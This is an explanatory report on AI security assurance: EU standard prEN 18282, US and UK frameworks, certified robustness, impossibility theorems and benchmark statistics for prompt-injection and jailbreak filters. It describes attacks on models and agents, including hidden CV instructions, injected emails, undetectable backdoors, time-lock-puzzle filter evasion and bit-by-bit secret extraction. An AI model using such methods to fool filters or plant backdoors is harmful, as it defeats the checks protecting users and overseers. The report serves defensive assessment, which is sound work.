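For the CV-scoring system, the assets would include the past hiring decisions used for training. One vulnerability is that the model can't reliably distinguish a CV's contents from an instruction, and one threat is a candidate who exploits this. The provider could strip hidden text from CVs (prevention), flag any CV that mentions the scoring system (detection) and stop the model from approving anyone without human review (control). It would then test these measures, compare the results with its acceptance criteria and record everything.

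Clause 10 has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems named in Article 15(5). Generative AI has a single heading and about a page of text. The drafters define direct and indirect prompt injection, but a page is very little for the attacks that matter most to many current products.

Clause 11 has headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team testing (in which people play the attacker). One subclause covers "attacker knowledge assumptions", which is encouraging because a test result means little without a threat model. Another covers "life cycle triggers", presumably events that require a new test. The headings don't show whether the attacker must be allowed to adapt to the defence, or how many attempts the attacker gets.

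The draft also leaves out ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers that run a model. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the original proposal for the standard, quoted an earlier version of the Commission's request that included attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure. The narrower scope is reasonable, since other standards cover servers, but it limits the presumption of conformity. If someone uses a stolen password to replace the model, conformity with prEN 18282 shouldn't help the provider much. The drafters should make this clear in Annex ZA.

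### How one definition travelled

Guidance can enter a legal standard without anyone citing it as binding. For example, the draft European standard prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning, with slight changes, from ISO/IEC DIS 27090, although it doesn't require anyone to follow that draft international guidance.

According to a source note in the draft, the ISO text referred to an attacker who manipulates "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour", and CEN-CENELEC replaced this with "data used to train the model, affecting the AI system's behaviour". The change seems to shift the wording from the attacker's aim to the attack's effect. The new wording might not cover a case where someone corrupts a dataset but the finished model behaves normally, although the draft's general definition of an attack includes attempts.

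The European definition also includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes", meaning data that a system looks up while answering. The source note doesn't list this phrase among the changes, so either it was already in the ISO text or the drafters didn't record adding it. The phrase makes the term much broader than in Article 15(5), where data poisoning means manipulating the training data set. Under the draft's definition, data poisoning could also include planting a false document in a company's online help pages for a chatbot to find. If that document contains instructions, the attack also fits the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection.

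A vendor could therefore say that its product "resists data poisoning" after testing only the training data. That claim would be accurate under the Act's meaning of the term but incomplete under the draft's. The European Commission requires drafters to flag any definition that differs from one in the Act, and the Act's definition prevails. But the Act uses "data poisoning" only as a label in Article 15(5), without formally defining it, so lawyers could disagree about whether this rule applies.

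### Objective criteria and justified exceptions

The draft standard prEN 18282 states that it "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. That sentence was already in the original proposal. However, the introduction also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against every possible attack.

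These statements are compatible. A fire door rated for 60 minutes has passed an objective test, although nobody expects it to withstand fire forever. An AI security standard could similarly specify the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the maximum allowed success rate.

It isn't clear that prEN 18282 does this. Its subclause on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as four other headings, so it must be very short. It can hardly contain numerical limits for every kind of attack and system, and probably has providers set their own. That would be defensible, since an attack success rate that is tolerable for sorting holiday photos could be disastrous for recommending drug doses. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes matching the Act's requirements, including cybersecurity, to how severe and uncertain the risks are. But if each provider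 chooses its own limit, two systems can both meet the standard with very different levels of protection.

A criterion can also be objective but weak. Suppose a provider decides to accept a system if none of 100 attacks succeeds. Anyone can check whether the system passed. But even if the attacks are a random sample of those the system will face, zero successes in 100 is consistent with a true success rate of almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator would learn even less from a test that uses only old attacks.

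The exception for alternative measures is harder to reconcile with objective criteria. When a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use a different measure if it justifies this in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because defences that work for an image classifier may not exist for a language model. But "reasonably attainable" is vague, and the provider is the first to judge whether its own justification is good enough. A careful provider might explain that it restricted what the system can do because no known method detects a certain attack, while a careless one might write only that better testing was too expensive.

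It is also unclear whether a provider that uses this exception keeps the full presumption of conformity. The provider could argue that it followed the standard, because the exception is part of the draft. A regulator could reply that it can't presume a measure is adequate when the standard doesn't describe it. It would help if the Commission settled this before citing the standard.

### Dates set by the Digital Omnibus

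The duties in Article 15(5) don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which names the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, 16 months later than planned.
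- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, a year later than planned.

Systems already in service before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15(5) as long as it never significantly redesigns the tool. Such a tool could be a poor choice for a security-conscious buyer, because new attacks tend to defeat old systems that nobody updates.

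The outcome of the 2026 enquiry on prEN 18282 isn't public. The draft went to the national bodies in May, and DIN took comments from the German public until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry lists the start of the enquiry but no result, with a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. In October, the European Parliament still described every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as under development.

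If the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), work on the next version would then start immediately after publication. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to the Official Journal. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 would gain legal effect in April, more than seven months before the first deadline. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little room for delay. If CEN and CENELEC miss that date too, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a new one.

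### State safe harbours in the United States

No federal law in the United States corresponds to Article 15(5), but some state legislatures have rewarded companies for following NIST guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The Profile, a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, covers security risks including prompt injection and data poisoning.

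The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile. This reference keeps the law up to date, but it also lets NIST change what qualifies for the defence without a vote in Texas.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The act mainly covered discrimination by high-risk systems. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so a company should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 wording.

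Neither defence certifies that a system resists attack. NIST's framework describes how to manage risk, and a company can follow it carefully and still sell a system that fails under a determined attack. If a vendor advertises its "safe harbour status" as evidence of security, a buyer should ask for test results.

Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so whether the state defences survive depends on Congress, the courts and the states themselves.

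### Britain's voluntary code

The British government's code of practice on AI security is voluntary and carries no penalties. The ETSI standard based on it, EN 304 223, is also voluntary. The AI Standards Hub says the government plans to promote the standard through training, workshops and mappings. A buyer can make either document binding by writing it into a contract, as with NIST's guidance.

The code could also influence EU law indirectly. The European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, particularly for the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. British advice could therefore end up in a standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity with an EU law that Britain has no vote on. British experts can also influence the standard directly, because the UK is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. If the standard passes, the UK's standards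 body will have to adopt it as a national standard, although the AI Act doesn't apply in the UK.

### Good practice or a legal shield

The main argument for giving standards legal weight is that most providers aren't experts on attacks. A company with 20 employees that makes software for hospitals is unlikely to follow the research on data poisoning. A standard can give it steps to follow, such as listing its data sources, recording its assumptions about attackers and testing the system before selling it. The presumption gives the company a reason to do this work, and a regulator can examine the documentation after an incident. Without a standard, each company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and some will choose the cheapest interpretation.

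The opposing argument is that companies will do only what the standard requires. If the standard accepts a fixed test, a provider could pass with one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat. The provider would then have a good score and a legal presumption in its favour, and an authority would need its own skilled attackers to prove the system inadequate. An authority without such staff may rarely manage to rebut the presumption, even though the law allows it.

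This danger seems serious, but it is a reason to write better testing clauses, not to keep standards out of the law. Drafters can do this without predicting next year's attacks, by requiring that testers know how the defence works, are allowed to adapt their attacks to it and get a stated number of attempts. The Commission's definition of the state of the art shouldn't prevent such requirements, since security researchers have accepted for years that attackers adapt, even if the latest automated attacks are still experimental.

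The Commission can also cite a standard but withhold the presumption of conformity where a clause is weak. It did this in January 2025 with EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for radio equipment. The standards let a device's user choose not to set a password, and the Commission denied the presumption to devices that allow this. It could treat prEN 18282 the same way by denying the presumption to providers that rely on alternative measures or test only against fixed attacks.

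## Mathematical proofs of security and their limits

A provider could avoid arguments about which attacks to test by proving that no attack of a certain kind can work. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change for any alteration of the input within a stated limit. Unlike a test, it covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. The limit is often much narrower than a buyer would guess from the word "certified".

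### How randomized smoothing works

For large image classifiers, the best-known method is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the small changes an attacker would make, so those changes tend not to affect the answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If $p$ is more than half and all other answers share the remaining probability, the majority answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the image by a distance of less than

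$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that gives the winning answer with probability $p$ on the original image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, that classifier's probability of giving the same answer falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, this probability is 63% at a distance of 1 and reaches 50% at 1.16, where the majority could flip. Every other classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works inside.

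Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, it takes about 300 copies to conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a vendor should state that chance.

### What a radius of 1.16 means for an image

Cohen and colleagues measure the distance between two images by squaring the change in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A distance of 1.16 is equivalent to changing 100 pixels by about 30 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 9. The markings that turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign would probably be far beyond this distance, since changing 1,000 pixels by 100 levels already gives a distance of about 12.

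Rotating or shifting an image slightly can also exceed the radius, because it changes so many pixels at once. The guarantee does not cover poisoning, model theft or prompt injection.

Each image has its own certified radius, and some have none. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed classifier was right on 57% of unaltered images. For 37% of images, its answer was right and provably couldn't be changed by any alteration within a distance of 1.0. At a distance of 2.0, this fell to 19%. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. With $\sigma = 1.0$, accuracy on unaltered images was only 44%. These figures are old, but they show what to check in a vendor's claim. If a vendor advertised the $\sigma = 0.5$ classifier as "certified to a distance of 1.0", the claim would be true for 37% of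 the images.

Some other methods calculate how a change could spread through each layer of the network, which avoids the sampling error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these formal verification methods require a lot of computation and can handle only certain mathematical operations.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Their main point is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of answer but does not show that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered an image, the system may give the wrong answer and certify it. In an extreme case, a useless classifier could ignore the image and always favour the same answer with probability 0.75, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it would still give every image a certified radius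 of 0.34.

The best reply is that researchers normally report certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers on labelled test images, so the useless classifier would score badly. If a classifier labels an original image correctly with a certified radius of 1.16, an attacker who changes the image by less than that can't cause a wrong answer. The proof therefore supports a claim about how often attacks of limited size will fail on images like those in the test, but it doesn't justify marking an incoming image as "certified safe", because the system has no record of what the image looked like before anyone altered it.

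Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who learn from the radius where they needn't search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This seems a good precaution, but the risk isn't a reason to avoid calculating certificates, since the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the radius.

A more serious objection is that attackers don't have to use the certificate's measure of distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker changes every value by one level out of 255, no human would notice, but the total distance is about 1.5, already outside a radius of 1.16. Defenders of certification can fairly say that every test has a threat model too, and that a certificate at least states its own precisely. Researchers have also begun to certify against other kinds of change, such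 as a limited number of edits to a sequence. But a certificate only helps a buyer whose attackers are limited in the way it assumes.

Results on standard photo collections may not carry over to a buyer's own images, researchers rarely compare how much computation different methods need, and the code is mostly at the research stage. A vendor could address most of these practical problems by testing on the buyer's data and publishing how much computation its method needs.

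Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, which would make certification "security theater". This is their answer to the view that any improvement in security is worth having, even an incomplete one. Their prediction about users' behaviour is plausible, and they call for research on it, but it is an argument against careless marketing more than against the mathematics. For the attacks it covers, a certificate measured on relevant data is better evidence than any test score.

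### Impossibility results and their assumptions

Other theorems show what defences can't do. They are useful against sweeping claims, although people often quote them without their assumptions.

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images is hardly easier than classifying them correctly. The result applies when a vendor says that its system doesn't need to classify altered images correctly because it detects and rejects them. Suppose a detector handles every change up to a distance $\epsilon$, either by rejecting the altered image or by classifying it correctly. Then one can build a classifier that correctly classifies images under every change up to $\epsilon/2$ and never rejects any. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts,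 and uses the label the detector gives that image.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but the theorem is still a good way to test whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible. If a detector achieves 90% accuracy against changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, there must be a classifier that achieves 90% against changes of up to 4. On one common set of images, the best known classifier at the time managed about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known, though their developers had never claimed such an advance. Attackers had already broken many of these detectors completely.

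The theorem covers every change within some distance, while CrowdStrike's 99% figure is a detection rate on a particular set of attacks, so the two don't contradict each other.

Buyers may also want a guarantee that a model has no backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets someone control its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits in their applications so that the bank approves them.

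"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious firm hired to train a model for a bank can plant a backdoor in any model, which lets the firm change the model's output by slightly altering the input. If the bank can only query the model, it can't find a single input where the output differs from that of a model without the backdoor. For two simple types of model, the bank can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and training data, because the firm follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both proofs assume that certain problems in cryptography and mathematics are too hard to solve efficiently. NIST's guidance wrongly calls these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", since someone with unlimited computing power could detect them.

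A classifier with a backdoor could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one, which makes certification difficult. Smoothing avoids this problem by changing how the classifier is used instead of inspecting it. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius can't change the majority answer. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a trigger that changes the input by more than that radius.

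An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples. If the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender can run the same procedure and learn it too. The defender needs access to the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, which may be very hard to get. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them, depending on the mathematical properties of the correct answers.

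The main result on filters for language models is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The paper also proves that harmful outputs can be undetectable, even to a filter that runs longer than the model.

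Both proofs use models built for the purpose, and the proof about output filters also uses a specially constructed standard of harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models are contrived, but conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which show only that some models defeat every filter of the kind considered. In their defence, Ball and colleagues cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that was supposedly contrived, but that thieves used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The example is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that a particular filter fails on a particular model.

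*LLM Censorship* (2023) describes a simpler attack that needs no cryptography. The attacker asks several permitted questions and combines the answers into something forbidden. A filter that judges each answer separately won't detect this.

Vassilev uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that guardrails cannot be fully robust. This argument is less convincing, although it looks even more general. Gödel showed that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. In Vassilev's proof, the unprovable statement is that no short program can produce a certain prompt. This statement is about the prompt's complexity, not its harmfulness, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. David C's explanation of why models confuse data with instructions is a much better reason to doubt promises of complete protection.

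NIST's summary of theoretical limits, in the 2025 guidance by Vassilev and colleagues, takes up less than a page. It describes the design of defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process" and notes that formal verification is so expensive that fields such as avionics use it mainly where regulations require it. This suggests that AI vendors may not pay for proofs voluntarily either. The summary also states that detecting altered inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, but it omits the halved distance and the impractical search. A standards body should take these conditions from Tramèr's paper instead of copying NIST's sentence.

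Each of these results leaves room for a narrower claim:

| Sweeping claim | Result against it | Narrower claim that could be true |
|---|---|---|
| "Our detector catches any small alteration." | Tramèr | It catches alterations up to a stated distance, at a rate consistent with the best classifiers at half that distance. |
| "We inspected this model and it has no backdoor." | Goldwasser and colleagues | The buyer supplied the random numbers and verified that the training followed the agreed procedure. |
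| "Our filter makes any language model safe." | Ball and colleagues | The filter blocked a stated share of stated attacks on a named model. |
| "We check every answer, so nobody can misuse the model." | *LLM Censorship* | The check blocks most answers that are harmful on their own. |

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing is harder to apply to text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. SmoothLLM was the first method with a certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the results.

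*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee, which depends on how likely each altered copy is to resist the jailbreak. If that probability is 80%, at least half of ten copies will resist 99.4% of the time. If it is 40%, at least half will resist 37% of the time. To calculate the probability for each copy, the proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed.

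*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice. The success rate of real jailbreaks declines gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper proposes a weaker, more realistic assumption, that a jailbreak fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. However, the estimate of that probability comes from known attacks. A plainly worded, persuasive request might survive many typos, and then the certificate wouldn't apply. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images doesn't have this weakness, because it assumes only a limit on the size of the attacker's change.

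Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead limit the number of changes to the input. Their certificate covers only variants within that limit, so it gives no protection against an attacker who writes a completely different prompt. In their experiments on Llama-3, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the proof does not guarantee that reduction. Researchers are also working on certificates for whole conversations, as in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026).

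### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Another approach is to assume that someone will deceive the model and use ordinary software to limit the damage. NIST's guidance suggests this for systems that read untrusted text. Security properties are much easier to prove for such software than for the model, because the software follows fixed rules.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels every piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, and one email contains an instruction to forward private messages to an attacker. If the agent reads that email directly, FIDES labels all its later decisions as untrusted and blocks it from sending anything. So that the agent can still do its job, FIDES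 stores the emails where the agent can refer to them without reading them, and a separate model with no access to tools writes the summary.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. It formally guarantees that secret data won't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover indirect leaks. For example, if an agent sends a harmless message only when an account balance is above £10,000, the recipient learns something about the balance. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or network traffic, and it assumes that the user's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

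In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a stronger guarantee that also covers many indirect leaks. Their proof is machine-checked and applies to the program that actually runs the agent. Such a proof is valuable because designs without one can have subtle flaws. For example, they found that an attacker could extract a whole secret from CaMeL, a leading earlier system, one bit at a time by repeatedly observing whether the system blocked an attempt.

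On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on the agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Only 423 of those runs tested the defence, because in the other two-thirds or so, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never have included. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the agent is allowed to approve the use of untrusted data when a task requires it. Removing that permission blocks the attack but makes some legitimate tasks impossible.

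Strict rules can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With the same model and no attacks, Garby and colleagues' agent completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL with its policies switched on completed 18.

These guarantees limit what a system can do, but they don't ensure that its judgements are right. In the CV-scoring system from David C's example, they could stop an instruction hidden in a CV from making the model email other candidates' data to a stranger, but not from raising the candidate's score, because the score has to depend on the CV. Restricting the model to a yes or no wouldn't help either, because the instruction could still produce the "yes" the candidate wants.

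### Questions about "guaranteed", "certified" and "provably"

An assessor should first find out whether the word refers to a theorem at all. A certificate from an auditor is an opinion, not a proof. If there is a theorem, the assessor should ask:

- What exactly can't happen? "The answer can't change" and "this data can't reach an outsider" are both possible answers, but "the system is secure" isn't.
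- Which attacks does the proof cover? The vendor should be able to translate a radius into a concrete example, and name a realistic attack that falls outside it.
- What does the proof assume, and has anyone checked this for the product? An assumption about how attackers will behave, like the one behind SmoothLLM's certificate, needs more scrutiny than a limit on what they can change.
- For what share of inputs does the guarantee hold, on data like the buyer's? The vendor should also give the cost in accuracy or completed tasks.
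- Does the proof apply to the code that customers run, or only to an idealised version? If the vendor has updated the product since, the proof may no longer apply.
- Which of the advertised numbers come from the proof, and which from tests?

If the vendor can't produce a theorem, the assessor should treat the claim as a test result and ask who attacked the system and how hard they tried.

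## Tests against a fixed set of attacks

A vendor without a mathematical proof of security usually offers a benchmark result. A benchmark is a stored collection of attacks. The tester sends each attack to the system, a person or a program judges whether it worked, and the result is a single percentage. If the system is a filter, the collection also includes harmless messages to measure false alarms.

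Practitioners like benchmarks because they cost little to run, developers can repeat them after every update, and buyers can compare products by one number. NIST (2025) lists several public benchmarks in its guidance, including AgentDojo for prompt injection and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks.

Failing a benchmark is strong evidence that a system is weak. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) built a test from 25 jailbreak templates, ran it on nine recently released language models, and found all nine vulnerable to some degree. Passing a benchmark is much weaker evidence that a system is secure.

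### How much a clean result proves

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no successes can rule out, at 95% confidence, only those values of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large $n$ the highest rate that the tester can't rule out is

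$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 100 attempts gets through at least once 63% of the time. To show that such an attacker would get through less than 5% of the time, the tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

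Small benchmarks give much less precise results. If a tenth model had resisted all 25 of Lempinen and colleagues' templates, the true success rate of such attacks against it could still be as high as 11%. Scoring errors add uncertainty because the test uses another language model to judge whether each attack worked. That judge is right 92% of the time, so it probably misjudges about two attacks in 25.

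These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, which is often false. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters and general-purpose models used as filters. One of its collections has 6,406 jailbreak prompts made from 720 basic requests, and another has 9,069 prompts made from only 11. Reusing requests is a sensible way to compare disguises, but a filter that catches a request in one disguise may be more likely to catch it in another. If a tester makes 300 attempts by rewording ten prompts 30 times each, and all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent attempts, and a clean result is consistent with a true success rate of 26%.

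Running the same attack many times has a similar problem. Language models are partly random, so Lempinen and colleagues recommend repeated runs under the same conditions. These runs show how reliably that attack works, but not whether a different one would work.

The more serious problem is that $p$ is the success rate only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Real attackers look for an attack that works and then reuse it, rather than picking attacks at random. However many old attacks fail, their failure doesn't limit how often a new one will succeed.

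### False alarms and rare attacks

Testers need to measure the false alarm rate with the same care. In the earlier example, where one message in 10,000 was an attack, a 1% rate meant about a hundred false alarms for each real attack. Reducing that to one would require a rate of 0.01%. To demonstrate that rate by the rule of three, a tester would need to run 30,000 independent harmless messages without a false alarm.

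*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of prompt injection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, Meta's PromptGuard caught 9.4% of attacks and the paper's new detector caught 65.3%. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, PromptGuard would raise about 106 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the new detector would raise about 15. The comparison may overstate the new detector's advantage, since it was trained on one part of the paper's benchmark and tested on another.

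Meta's researchers chose a more lenient setting for the next version, PromptGuard 2. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports how many attacks this version catches at a false alarm rate of 1%. In AgentDojo, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Both methods allow fair comparisons because a detector can't score well by blocking everything. But a company that handles millions of messages a day may find even 1% far too high, and it can't infer from the detection rate at 1% how many attacks the detector would catch at 0.1%.

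### Faulty attack code

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack code doesn't work properly. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a benchmark that tests attacks instead of defences. They ran 102 evasion attacks on nine neural networks, using two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack had the same query limit. They compared each attack's results with the best that any of the attacks achieved at every size of alteration to the images. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any size.

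Some of the differences came from the software rather than the attack. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% with the version from one public library, AdvLib, and only 26% with the version from another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to small details, such as how many times the attack restarts from a new position. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions.

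A developer who downloaded a weaker version of the attack code would find fewer successful attacks and report in good faith that the model was robust. An assessor can catch the worst cases with little effort by asking the tester to run the same code on an undefended model. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably broken. The test report should also name the attack library and its version.

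AttackBench compares attacks only with each other, so it can't show that its best attacks are good enough. If all 102 attacks miss the same weakness, the top score is still 100%.

### Developers who choose their own tests

Even when the code works, the result depends on which attacks the tester includes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten image classifiers from a public leaderboard that ranks them against one kind of attack, in which the attacker may change every pixel slightly. It also tested them against other kinds, such as attacks in which the total change is limited instead of the change to each pixel. Each model's lowest accuracy across these tests was, on average, 23.5 percentage points below its accuracy in the original test.

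Talluri suggests that the field's habits encourage inflated results, because the people who propose a defence choose the attacks used to test it and then report averages. Talluri calls this a "plausible interpretation" and doesn't test it, but cites a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. All but one did worse than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 points. Honest mistakes could explain some of this, but if they explained all of it, one would expect more models to have done better than reported.

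Talluri's own paper gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points in the abstract but 11.2 in the results section. Talluri also tuned a quick screening test on the same leaderboard used to validate it, and acknowledges that the thresholds may not suit other data.

### Independent tests of commercial filters

Buyers of prompt filters have an unusually good chance to compare vendors' figures with independent ones. Lakera, the vendor of Lakera Guard, advertises a score of 97.7% on PINT, a benchmark Lakera created, and a false positive rate of 0.16%. Lakera says that PINT has 3,007 English inputs, some from public datasets and some from the company's own database of attacks, and that it will never train Lakera Guard directly on any of them. Lakera Guard came first in a Lakera score table with 98.1% in June 2024, ahead of Amazon's filter at 92.8% and Meta's at 90.4%.

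*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) reported much lower figures. Palit and Woods found 13 filtering tools on the market in 2024 but could test only seven, because some vendors didn't take part. They wrote or generated 500 prompts, about three-quarters of them malicious, for applications such as a banking chatbot, and also used a public collection from the company Deepset. Waibl and colleagues later tested Lakera Guard in its default setting.

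| Test of Lakera Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods, prompts alone | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| Palit and Woods, with the application's instructions | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Palit and Woods, Deepset collection | 70.7% | 0.7% |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |

The 81.9% false positive rate comes from an unusual set of harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues disguised innocent requests as jailbreaks, for example by writing them in code, and counted it as an error if a filter blocked them. They reason that a filter should judge what a person wants, not how the message looks. A vendor could reasonably reply that few honest customers write to a bank in code. Lakera also says that it gets false positive rates of 0.1–0.2% by tuning the filter to each customer's application. The advertised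 0.16% and the measured 81.9% could therefore both be accurate. A buyer should ask which filter setting and messages the advertised figure is based on, and then measure the rate on its own traffic.

The choice of harmless prompts makes a similar difference for Meta's detectors. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that PromptGuard flagged 0.6% of the harmless prompts in a collection the researchers had revised. PromptGuard 2 flagged more than 25% of harmless prompts on average across Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak collections, but only because of one collection, whose harmless prompts were all disguised versions of a single sentence.

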